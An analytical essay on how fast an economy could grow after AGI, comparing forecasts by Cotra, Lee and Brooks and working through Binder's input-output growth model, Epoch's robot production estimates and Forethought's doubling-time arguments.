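Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. Vasco Grilo, who reposted it, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little information about how likely it is. Binder describes what would follow from AGI but gives no date for it. Other people give dates, but for different events.

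In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and people with good forecasting records about AGI, which it defined as an AI better than professionals in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. Cotra and Lee estimate when AI might become self-sufficient, which would also require it to mine, build and repair. Brooks estimates when robots might gain particular skills.

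| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | AI could keep multiplying if every human died | More likely than not by early 2036, possibly by 2031 |
| Lee | The same | Median about 50 years away; under 10% within 20 years; 10–20% never |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI in non-physical jobs | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Its best forecasters | The same | Median 2047, on the same condition |
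| Brooks | Dexterous robot hands generally available | Not before 2030; by 2040, he hopes |

Cotra's date for machines that need no people is more than ten years earlier than the institute's medians for office work alone. Some of the gap comes from different definitions, because AIs could keep a power station running without outperforming the best lawyers. Most of it probably reflects disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

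Brooks's dates are for robot hands that people can buy, which would be much less skilled than human hands. In his ten-year forecasts, he predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. If robots need a kind of touch sensing that nobody has yet worked out, his rule would put even a laboratory demonstration in the late 2030s or 2040s.

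Cotra's forecast assumes that robots can manage with less dexterous hands than Brooks thinks necessary. Part of it doesn't depend on humanoid robots, because she thinks superintelligent AI might instead invent tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological ones. Readers who doubt that such machines are near have reason to expect self-sufficiency later than she does.

Cotra suggests a way to turn the argument about the robot route into a calculation. If factories made 10,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled their output every year, they would make about 10 million in 2036. By then there would be about 20 million in all, if none wore out. Cotra pictures an AI population that needs millions of robot bodies, so her date is feasible on this schedule. Lee pictures 100 million to a billion robots. The total would pass 100 million in about 2039 and a billion in about 2042.

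Those years are still far earlier than Lee's median, because he doesn't think the doubling has begun. He allows 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to robots in such numbers, but he thinks nobody has yet built a prototype that matches a human worker's skill, cost and durability. Cotra thinks the bodies of today's humanoids may already be good enough and need only better software. If general-purpose robotics stagnates over the next couple of years, she says, she would expect the robot route to take longer. Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, as a sign that he was wrong.

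## How fast a fully automated economy could double

At its recent pace, the American economy takes roughly 30 years to double. Binder calculates that if machines did all the work, physical output could double about once a year, even with today's production methods. This is a maximum rate, which assumes that the economy reinvests everything it produces.

### The payback time of one robot

A robot's payback time is how long it must work to cover its own cost. If a $30,000 robot replaces labour that costs $30 an hour, and works all 8,760 hours of the year, then

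payback time = $30,000 / ($30 × 8,760) = 0.114 years

or about six weeks. The price is a guess about mass production. Part 1 of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the current cost of a humanoid in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $100,000, the payback time would be 20 weeks.

Robots could not keep doubling in number every six weeks, a rate that would turn one robot into more than 400 within a year. The $30,000 price of a robot from an existing factory covers only a small share of the cost of that factory, and even smaller shares of the cost of the steel mill, copper mine and power station behind it, because each of them serves many customers for decades. If robots kept doubling every six weeks, all these plants would soon reach full capacity and have to double every six weeks too. They can't, because a power station takes years to generate electricity worth as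 much as the station cost.

The robot's work would also lose value as robots became more common. It is worth $30 an hour only while human labour is scarce enough to cost that much. If an hour of work were worth $3, the payback time would be more than a year.

### The growth formula

Growth therefore depends on how fast the whole stock of machines, buildings and mines can reproduce itself. Von Neumann, who designed the self-copying machine, also studied this problem in a 1937 paper on economic growth. According to QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)*, there is a maximum rate at which all the industries can grow together if two conditions hold. Each good that the economy uses must be made by at least one process, and no process may make something from nothing. The first condition amounts to full closure of materials and parts.

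For an economy described by an input-output table, the formula is

x = Ax + (g + d)Kx

As in the central planner's equation, x is the list of yearly outputs and Ax is what the industries use up. K lists the capital (equipment and buildings) each industry needs per unit of yearly output, so Kx is the total stock of capital. Each year a share d of the stock wears out, and the stock grows at the rate g. People consume nothing in this equation, so everything the industries don't use up replaces worn-out capital or adds to the stock. The largest g that satisfies the equation is the von Neumann growth rate.

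An imaginary economy with only two industries shows how this works. One makes machines and the other makes material:

| To make one unit a year | Machines used up | Material used up | Stock of machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine industry | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Material industry | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A tenth of the stock wears out each year, so d is 0.1. Suppose the economy makes 100 machines a year. They require 40 units of material, and since the material industry uses up a fifth of its own output, it has to make 50. The two industries use up 10 machines each, perhaps as tools and spare parts, which leaves 80 of the 100. The total stock is 80 machines in the machine industry and 25 in the material industry, or 105. Replacing worn-out machines takes 10.5 of the remaining 80, and the other 69.5 add to the stock. Therefore

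g = 69.5 / 105 ≈ 0.66 a year

doubling time = 0.693 / 0.66 ≈ 1.05 years

Working hours make a big difference. If both industries ran their machines for twice as many hours, they would need half as many machines for the same output. If machines still wore out at the same yearly rate, g would be about 1.42 and the economy would double in less than six months.

The proportions between industries matter too. If the material industry made 60 units instead of 50, the extra 10 would pile up unused, and the machines that made them could have been making more machines.

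### Binder's rate for American industry

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this formula to 398 American industries. Binder took A from the 2017 tables of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) and built K from BEA records of about 60 types of equipment and buildings. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year and buildings 2–4%. Private companies also depend on public roads, water systems and power plants, so he added about $7 trillion of these, bringing the total to roughly $34 trillion.

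He then replaced the workers with robots and computing, which each industry has to buy in proportion to its wage bill. In his central case, a $30,000 robot body does the physical work of about four full-time employees because it works around the clock. A server with eight AI processors, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, does the mental work of about 130 employees. The second figure relies on researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that about 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match a human brain.

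The growth rate also depends on how intensively plants run. The US Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could produce if they staffed their plants day and night in a national emergency, with normal stops for maintenance. Binder uses the answers as one of four levels of utilization, and estimates these yearly growth rates:

| Utilization | Free labour | Central costs | Robots and computing cost ten times as much |
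|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Full production within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week, with no stops | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

He thinks an automated economy would probably operate between the last two levels. The central rate at emergency utilization is 0.788 a year. Because growth compounds during the year, output would increase by more than 78.8%. It would double in about ten and a half months and be 2.2 times as large after twelve.

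Binder first published higher growth rates, but on 9 May 2026 he recalibrated the robot and computing industries to make them more realistic, which he says lowered the rates moderately.

Robots and computing have little effect in the central case because they make up so little of the economy. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robot manufacturing accounts for 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%. Construction accounts for 19.5%, up from 4.7% today, and machinery for 17.1%, up from 1.1%. The economy would consist largely of industries that build and equip factories.

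Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in 1.5 years at emergency utilization. But this test doesn't cover Carlsmith's full plausible range for the computing AI needs, which runs from a hundredth of his central estimate to a hundred times it. If AI needed a hundred times as much computing, chips and data centres would take up far more of the economy's output and growth would slow much more.

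American industry isn't unusually suited to this kind of growth. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries with a coarser table of 45 industries. He considers the data for Ireland and the United Kingdom unreliable. Among the other countries, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. At current utilization, even Germany's industry could double in 1.8 years.

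### Delays, ores, energy and consumption

Binder also tested several things that would slow growth, one at a time. All these rates use emergency utilization and central costs, and the doubling times follow from them:

| Change | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Buildings wait six months and equipment five weeks before use | 0.66 | 1.1 years |
| Buildings wait two years and equipment six months | 0.46 | 1.5 years |
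| Mining, oil and gas need twice as much capital | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Mining, oil and gas need ten times as much capital | 0.32 | 2.2 years |
| Nuclear power replaces fossil fuels, at 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar power with four hours of batteries replaces fossil fuels, at 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

Delays slow growth because steel in a half-finished factory produces nothing. If capital waits L years before use, an economy growing at rate g has to start e^(gL) times as much building work as it would without the delay. If g is 0.68 a year, a six-month wait means starting 40% more. The average wait is about half the construction time, because builders add materials gradually. TSMC took about three and a half years from the start of construction in Arizona to volume production. If every building in the economy took that long, the average wait would be a bit less than two years,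 and the economy could still double in about a year and a half.

Poorer ores would slow growth very little. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of machines and buildings would mean mining about as much copper as has ever been mined. Miners would have to move from ore with about 0.5% copper to ore with 0.37%, so they would process about 1.4 times as much rock per tonne of metal and need proportionally more equipment. But mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc is such a small part of the economy that doubling the capital it needs lowers the growth rate only from 0.788 to 0.786.

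This holds for the first few doublings. In an economy ten times today's size, the ore would contain about 0.15% copper. Below roughly 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could use aluminium for most wiring instead, since it is abundant and many power lines already use it.

Oil would run short much sooner. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that doubling the capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel everyone burns in the meantime. A fivefold increase would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than remains. An economy that doubled every year would reach this limit in two or three years. It could burn coal for much longer, but the damage to the climate would be catastrophic.

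At today's production costs, Binder therefore expects an economy that gave up fossil fuels to take closer to two years than one to double. His summary in *The AI Industrial Explosion* is more optimistic. There he allows for poorer ores and cleaner energy by only doubling the capital needed for mining and fossil fuels, which lowers the growth rate to 0.70. Short delays then lower it to 0.59, a doubling time of 1.2 years. But his own test of solar power with batteries gave 0.45 before any delays, and its four hours of storage wouldn't get a solar-powered grid through the night. With the same delays, this economy's growth rate would be about 0.4 and its doubling time about 1.7 years.

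All these rates assume that people consume nothing. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out capital, since there would be no workers for many more factories. Robots would remove that reason to stop investing, but people would still want to enjoy some of the output. A standard economic model, the Ramsey model, gives the best growth rate for a society that weighs consumption now against consumption later:

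chosen growth rate = (g − ρ) / η

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to them as they get richer. With η at about 1.5 and ρ at about 0.1, the combined rate of 0.59 falls to 0.32, and the economy doubles in 2.2 years. If factories ran every hour of the week, it would double in 1.2 years.

Binder also gives a simpler example, in which an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. He calls half conservative because countries and companies would compete to grow. Suppose two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one did so and the other reinvested half, the first would have more than twice the other's output after two years. This competition is a good reason to expect high investment, but half is still more than any large economy invests today. China,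 an unusually heavy investor, invests a little over 40% of its output. If the solar-powered economy reinvested half its output, it would take about three and a half years to double.

### Two rougher estimates

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar answer with much simpler arithmetic in a 2025 essay for Forethought, which they call a rough research note. They used two methods to estimate the initial doubling time of robots and other machines, assuming plenty of AI to control them but no better physical technology.

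The method they trust more compares how much a factory produces with how much it cost:

doubling time = value of the factory's capital / value it adds each year

A $1 billion factory that adds $0.5 billion of value a year would take two years to produce its own worth. For all American manufacturing in 2022, the essay gives $2.6 billion of value added and $5.4 billion of capital, which also gives about two years. The essay's summary table inverts the fraction used in this calculation, but its worked examples use it correctly.

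Those units are wrong by a factor of a thousand. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added, in current dollars* (2025) puts manufacturing's value added in 2022 at $2.6845 trillion. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026), which uses later BEA data, gives $2.668 trillion. The capital figure must be in trillions too, because the construction industry alone had $458 billion of fixed assets that year, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*. The mistake doesn't change the answer, because it affects both figures equally and cancels out.

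The method itself has larger gaps. It understates growth by ignoring compounding. If new factories immediately started helping to build more factories, a yearly return of 2.6 / 5.4, or 48%, would double the stock in 1.4 years. The method also ignores wear. If 10% of the capital wore out each year, the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years. Finally, it counts only manufacturing's own capital and leaves out the mines and power stations that would also have to grow.

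Davidson and Hadshar then shorten the doubling time from two years to about one, mainly because they expect very capable AI to run factories two to four times as productively. Binder also gets to about a year, but he assumes no such improvement in management and instead runs plants for more hours and counts the whole supply chain.

Their other method starts with how long a humanoid robot takes to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. They assume that a robot could do six times as much work, three times as much because it works day and night, and twice that because AI directs it to work as well as the best workers. It would then produce $240,000 worth of work a year and pay off a cost of $100,000 in five months.

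Unlike the six-week payback, this estimate corrects for the need to build new factories. A robot's price today includes the cost of factory space spread over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots had to double every year, the price of each year's robots would have to cover the full cost of new factory space, making this part of the price ten times as high. Rushed construction would raise it further. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to one or two years, but AI would then shorten it by taking over the paid design and planning work in robot production. Davidson and Hadshar again estimate a doubling time of about a year or less.

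The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Binder was one of the two people who suggested the factory method to Davidson and Hadshar, and that method is a simpler version of his own calculation. The "about a year" figure in Forethought's essay is also less certain than it sounds, since the essay's appendix concludes that the first doublings would probably take "on the order of a few years".

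### Fixed methods and hidden parts

Binder considers his estimate conservative because it uses 2017 production methods, which companies designed around human workers. A robot factory wouldn't need aisles, lighting or handles, and AI engineers would surely find cheaper ways to make things. Firms adopt a new method only if it helps them, so better knowledge should raise the maximum growth rate.

However, assuming fixed methods could also overstate growth in some ways. The formula assumes that an industry can grow to any size without its costs changing. Machinery would have to grow from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, and nobody knows whether the last new machine shop would work as well as the average shop of 2017. Running plants day and night would also wear out moving parts faster. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that if wear rose in step with output, growth would be about 0.025 a year lower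 at emergency utilization and about 0.09 lower if plants never stopped. These corrections are too small for wear alone to overturn the result.

Another problem is that the tables measure goods in dollars rather than physical quantities. An entry might show that a dollar's worth of cars requires five cents' worth of steel. If nobody changes how cars are made, later price changes don't matter, because a dollar's worth of steel at 2017 prices is a fixed quantity of steel. Binder thinks the tables are detailed enough for dollars to track physical quantities closely, but dollar figures can also include things that aren't physical. Ireland's growth rate comes out at 1.14, the highest of the 18 countries, because multinational companies record profits there that they earned with factories elsewhere. The same problem could distort the figures for individual American industries, though probably not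 enough to turn a doubling time of one year into ten.

I worry more about how coarse the industry categories are than about the dollar values. Binder's tables have 398 industries, but the figures for capital per dollar of output cover only about 70 broader groups, and each industry gets its group's average. A chip factory is therefore treated much like other electronics plants, even though it needs far more expensive equipment for each dollar of output. Specialised products such as lithography machines are counted as part of a larger industry. The calculation also assumes that the United States has no foreign trade, so American industry would have to make the lithography machines it now buys from ASML.

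Dividing the economy into more industries would not necessarily lower the growth rate. For the United States, going from 45 industries to 398 raised it from 0.54 to 0.61, because a finer table lets the economy expand efficient industries without also expanding the less efficient ones that a coarser table groups with them. The test with tenfold computing costs also suggests that chips could be much more expensive without stopping growth.

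But a part can be scarce without being expensive, so a table of average spending might not show the shortage. Similarly, NASA's lunar factory could have had 99.9% closure by mass while lacking most of the copper for its wiring. Suppose every chip factory needed a certain mirror, and mirror production could double only every three years. If nobody found a substitute, chip production would eventually grow at 0.23 a year, however cheap the mirrors were, and an economy that needed chips for every robot would slow down too.

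The best reply to the worry that scarce parts such as mirrors would slow growth is that a small industry can get as much money and equipment as it needs. If mirrors take two years to make, an economy can start making twice as many today. This works if more machines and AI workers can produce more mirrors, but not if the obstacle is know-how that only a few polishers have, at least until an AI learns it. Full automation assumes that AI has already learned it, so anyone who raises the know-how objection is disputing that assumption.

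### Who would buy the output?

Companies normally build factories because they expect customers. If output doubled every year, demand would have to double too, but there is a limit to how many cars a person wants, and many people might have lost the wages they used to spend. The growth formula leaves out demand, so it gives only the fastest growth that production allows.

Binder replies that people's material wants are far from satisfied. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and cheap production would create new wants, such as custom-built mansions. This is convincing for the first few years. But if output doubled every year, it would grow tenfold in three years and four months, so ordinary consumption could not support that rate for much longer unless people found a lot more to want.

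For most of that time, though, factories would mainly be selling to other factories. A mine would buy excavators, an excavator plant would buy steel, and a steel mill would buy ore from the mine. These purchases can grow quickly without a matching rise in household spending, as long as the factories' owners expect the extra capacity to be worth having. Governments might want it for weapons, and an arms race has no obvious point at which both sides have enough. Companies might want it to avoid falling behind their competitors. Neither motive depends on consumer demand for goods such as cars.

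Lost wages are a more serious problem for households than for the growth rate. If a few companies or governments owned the machines, they could keep ordering more machines from one another while people without other income bought very little. People would have more to spend if they owned shares in the machines, or if governments taxed the output and gave them some of it. That would leave less to reinvest, but on Binder's figures an economy that reinvested only half its output would still double in 20 months. The goods and services going to people would double just as fast.

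## The path from today's robots to machines that build machines

A doubling time of a year or two describes an economy that already has the right mix of mines, machine shops and robot factories. Today's economy is nowhere near that mix. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate for the nonprofit Epoch AI that the whole world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Other kinds of robot are more common, but their output is growing more slowly:

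| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust that trend, because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers so far want them for research or publicity. They put more weight on the figures for four-legged robots, which customers use for inspection and security.

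### If everyone suddenly wanted a robot

The Epoch study assumes that robots become able to do most manual work, making demand for them almost unlimited. Wars have caused similar surges in demand. American output of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the surge of the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year after it began. Growth in Soviet tank output rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold a year. Denain and Rivière conclude from the cases they consider most comparable that a surge multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Output of four-legged robots would then double every five to eight months instead of every ten.

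That range depends on which cases count as comparable. Small video-guided drones in the Ukraine war would give a multiplier of about 1.2, and American synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, would give more than 4. Wartime governments could also order car makers to build tanks, while robot makers would have to attract factories and suppliers by paying more.

New factories take time too. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China with unlimited funding. In most Western countries a new plant takes at least two years, although an existing American car plant could switch to making robots in six to ten months.

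They estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. The space estimate assumes that RoboFab, a small factory of 70,000 square feet owned by the American company Agility, will make 6,000 humanoids a year. It now makes 150 to 500. Even at 500 a year, making 10 million would take 12 times as much space as estimated. RoboFab also plans to employ 500 people, and staffing 110 million square feet at that ratio would take nearly 800,000. Car plants make about one vehicle a year for every ten square feet, which supports the more hopeful figures for a mature industry, but the first robot factories will probably be more like RoboFab.

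Among the parts, precision gears set the tightest limit. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so each major joint needs a reducer, a set of gears that trades speed for force. A fairly simple humanoid uses six planetary reducers, which suit joints that carry weight, and four cycloidal reducers, which suit elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Both figures give the same ceiling:

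3 million / 6 = 2 million / 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

That is about 30 times 2025 output, but it assumes that no other industry gets any of these gears. More dexterous hands would reduce the maximum. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and if other makers copied this design, a robot might need three times as many reducers.

Reducers are still much easier to make than chips, because their tolerances are in micrometres and the work needs no clean room. Denain and Rivière expect output to roughly quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think it could plausibly rise 10- to 30-fold if demand surged.

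If the surge came at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They call 5 to 10 million plausible, and say that more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves only about two years of fast growth. Even 1.5 million is about nine times the 2030 figure in Cotra's schedule, which starts at 10,000 in 2026 and doubles every year. But the Epoch study's forecast begins once a useful robot exists, and Lee and Brooks expect that step to take a long time.

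Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build robots. They assume that people manage, design and staff the factories throughout, because they expect the feedback from robot labour to matter only after the first few waves of production.

### How a small automated sector could outgrow the rest

Binder's simplest model of the transition consists of almost nothing but that feedback. Suppose that the existing economy produces Y a year, and that investors put a share s of this into a new sector in which machines do everything. The new sector also reinvests all its own output, so its capital, K, increases each year by

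gK + sY

where g is the maximum growth rate. If the sector starts with nothing, then after t years it has

K = (sY / g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Each unit of yearly output requires v units of capital, so the sector produces K / v a year. It catches up with the old economy, and total output has doubled, after

t = (1 / g) × ln(1 + gv / s)

With illustrative values of 0.7 for g, 3 for v and 0.1 for s, this is ln(22) / 0.7, or about 4.4 years. The new sector would produce 5% as much as the old economy after one year, 15% after two and 34% after three.

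The growth rate matters much more than the size of the investment, as these catch-up times in years show (v is 3 throughout):

| Share of output invested | g = 0.4 | g = 0.7 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 17.7 | 10.9 | 6.8 |

At a growth rate of 0.7, investing a hundredth as much delays the crossover by only six and a half years, because the sector soon pays for most of its own growth. In the United States, 0.1 per cent of output is roughly $30 billion a year, which one large company could afford.

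The formula treats capital as uniform and available in any quantity, though, which it isn't in real industries. A single advanced chip factory can cost $20 billion, so a sector that small couldn't contain a complete chip industry. It would have to keep buying chips from the old economy, and those purchases would have to double each time the sector doubled, like the imports of an incomplete lunar factory. In the 10% row, investors would have to redirect more than three-quarters of what the United States puts into buildings, equipment and housing, which is only about 13% of its output.

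Much of what the old economy makes is also useless for building factories. Binder therefore modelled 71 American industries separately, limiting each to the equipment it has and holding people's consumption at today's level. The machinery and metals industries could double within months, because they are small and can expand by displacing other production. Electricity would grow more slowly, because the industry is already large and power stations are expensive. Binder finds that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while robots would go from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. Converting existing buildings and machines would save a few months at most, because most of this stock is housing or already in use.

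The boom would make physical goods more expensive for a while. Investors would bid against one another for machine tools and builders, and idle factories would reopen. Binder thinks more people might work in factories until the robots arrived.

Binder's robot numbers are roughly in line with what the Epoch study calls plausible, although his factories have no human workers and Epoch's are staffed entirely by humans. One likely reason is that building times and existing suppliers limit growth in the first few years, whether humans or machines do the work. The agreement therefore gives some support to the figure of tens of millions of robots, but not to the faster growth that comes afterwards. Binder's four years begin when machines can do every job, so any delay in reaching that point would add to the four years.

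### Whether chips would hold growth back

Binder's tables group chips with other electronics, which could hide a chip shortage. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that leading-edge chips might be the main obstacle to doubling every year, because the industry is so complex and its lead times so long that money may not be enough to expand it quickly. The commenter still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital a growing economy needs, and that an industry with long lead times can start more projects at once. He admitted he had not looked into chips in detail.

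The hardware and electricity needed to control a robot workforce depend heavily on how much computing each AI worker needs. On Binder's central figures, 10 million robots could do the physical work of 40 million people. Controlling them would take about 300,000 servers, or 2.5 million processors, which would use nearly 4 gigawatts. A few very large data centres could provide that much computing. At the top of Carlsmith's range, the same robots would need 250 million processors and roughly three-quarters of the electricity that the United States generates.

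In Binder's table in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 a year. Growth is still very fast, but the reduction is large, so the table doesn't support his claim that such an increase "would not impact the growth rate significantly".

*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* argues that even a very clever AI has to run real wafers through the factory to find out how defects arise, and that spending can't easily solve this problem.

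Another commenter suggested increasing production of older chips, which don't need ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. That would avoid the worst shortage, but the robots would need more silicon and electricity to do the same work. Chips seem more likely to slow growth in the first few years than to set the long-run rate, because AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, while an automated economy would have years to add suppliers. The commenter who started the argument thought the shortage might come later, perhaps at the fourth doubling. Binder said he could easily separate chips from the rest of electronics in his tables, which would test the question better than intuition.

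### People who take instructions from AI

Binder's model begins with full automation, while Davidson and Hadshar's essay for Forethought starts earlier, with AI-directed human labour. AI would use recordings from workers' cameras and microphones to advise each worker, improve how factories run, and coordinate crews on large projects. This needs no new robots, so it could begin as soon as AI was good enough at the planning.

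The essay estimates that this would raise physical output about tenfold, from three factors:

2 × 3 × 2 = 12, or roughly 10

Workers would become about twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Better organisation would triple output, because the top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. The number of manual workers would also double as people left office jobs that AI had taken over.

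Tenfold is probably too high. Top firms are ahead partly because they hire better workers and own better machines, so multiplying the factors counts some of the same advantage twice. Good instructions also can't replace a missing machine, and existing equipment limits the gain. A plant that runs its machines 40 hours a week could produce 4.2 times as much by running them all 168, but many plants already run longer. Any further gain would need faster processes, less waste or more machines. Even if each factor were only 1.5, output would rise about 3.4-fold, far more than economists expect from AI.

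There is little evidence from real workplaces. Luna and Mona already direct human workers, though not well, and nobody has shown that an AI can double what a skilled builder or machinist produces.

### Robots that help to make robots

There is a limit to how efficiently people can work, so Davidson and Hadshar expect companies to turn increasingly to robots once better instructions stop raising output much. People would keep the tasks where they had the greatest advantage until machines were better at everything. Forethought stresses that a network of factories would do the copying together, so no single robot would need to copy itself. Butler imagined something similar. Many early robots would be humanoid, and later designs could take any shape that suited the work.

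At UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou, robots carry parts while people do much of the assembly. The crucial quantity at this stage is how much robots contribute to making more robots, and a population model from November 2026 shows how little anyone knows about it.

In *When will androids outnumber humans?*, Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026) consider robots made by human industry separately from robots made by other robots. For the first group, they fitted a curve that rises from about 10,000 humanoids in 2025 to a billion in 2050. The billion is Morgan Stanley's forecast, and the curve's shape between those dates comes from the bank's forecast for the United States. If the curve continued to 2100, there would be about 4 billion humanoids, compared with 10.2 billion people.

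For robots that other robots make, they define a production number:

P = (r / δ) × e^(Ka)

In this formula, r is the number of new robots that each working robot contributes per year while robots are few, δ is the share of robots that retires each year, and a is the number of robots in billions. K is positive if robots get better at this work as they multiply, and negative if they get in one another's way or run short of materials. Robot-made production sustains itself only if P is above 1. For example, if robots last ten years, δ is 0.1. If K is also zero, each robot must contribute more than 0.1 new robots per year.

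If each humanoid built 0.13 of a robot a year from 2050 onwards, and ordinary factories kept adding to the total, humanoids would just equal people in number by 2100. For humanoids to match people by 2050, their number would have to grow by an average of 73.5% a year for 25 years. Zaccone and colleagues present the 2050 case as a deliberately extreme test rather than a forecast.

They had no data from which to estimate r. They tried 4,096 combinations of the other uncertain quantities and found that r usually has to be between 0.095 and 0.34 for robots to equal people in number by 2100, but this range is not a forecast of r. Binder's calculations imply a far higher value. An r of 0.13 leaves growth of 0.03 a year after retirements, whereas an automated economy growing at 0.7 a year could turn a billion robots into more robots than people in a little over three years. The two models differ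 so much because Binder assumes that machines do every job in the supply chain, while r could be low if robots did all the assembly but people still ran the mines and chip plants.

A robot maker could begin to measure r by publishing how many hours of work go into each robot, including suppliers' work, and how many of those hours robots do.

### How falling costs would speed growth

Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. If robots and other machines cost half as much, the same resources build twice as many, so the machines multiply twice as fast. Forethought collects estimates of how many times production must double before the cost halves. The estimates are about 3 doublings for the economy as a whole, 1 to 2.5 for hardware and 2 to 10 for energy. Computer chips were exceptional and needed only about 0.2. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to need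 between 1 and 5.

Suppose that the number of robots first doubles in a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months:

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years

Mathematically, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so something must slow the process before then. After about 17 doublings, the doubling time would have fallen to a week. If the process began with 20 million robots, there would be more than 2.5 trillion by then, or over 300 for every person alive.

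Davidson and Hadshar think the Earth could power more than that. With 5% of the sunlight that reaches it, it could run 100 trillion robots at 100 watts each, about as much as a human body uses. That is a billion times the number of humanoids made so far, by their count. Over that much growth, their cautious learning curve cuts the doubling time from a year to a few days, and their middle one to a few hours. The most optimistic curve gives less than a second. No machine could dig up materials and build a copy of itself in that time, so learning curves can't hold over so many doublings, and the cautious result relies on the same kind of extrapolation.

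Cheaper robots alone would also hardly change growth in Binder's fastest-growing economy, because robot manufacturing is such a small part of it. Construction, machinery and metals would have to become cheaper too. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one kind of equipment with a poor learning curve could hold back the rest. Production can also become cheaper without becoming faster. For example, a chip factory could halve the price of a wafer and still need three months to process it.

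### Fruit flies, rats and solar panels

Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate the fastest rate at which machines might be able to replicate. In ideal conditions, a fruit fly population can double in days and a rat population in about six weeks. They chose animals with brains because a useful replicator has to respond to instructions, including instructions to stop copying itself and build something else.

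These comparisons belong to the essay's last stage, in which very small machines build larger ones. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, calls this stage atomically precise manufacturing. Smaller things tend to copy themselves faster, partly because they have more surface area relative to their volume for taking in materials. Molecular assemblers are still only a proposal, so the argument depends heavily on the comparisons with animals.

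Rats show that animals with complicated bodies, senses and brains can double in number in weeks under ideal conditions, but those conditions include as much food as they can eat. Rats that doubled every six weeks would be about 400 times as numerous after a year and would need 400 times as much grain, which would still take a season to grow. An economy has to produce its own inputs, so it should be compared with the rats and the farm together, and the farm grows much more slowly than the rats.

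This objection doesn't apply to algae, which need no farm to feed them, and the fastest-growing species double in a few hours. But neither algae nor rats can make steel, copper wire or processors.

Energy sets a more useful limit. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, it needs ten days to produce the energy used to make it. Even if all the panels' output went into making more panels, their number could not grow faster than a tenth per day, or double in less than about seven days. Today's large solar installations need about a year to produce the energy used to make them, so they could not double in less than about eight months.

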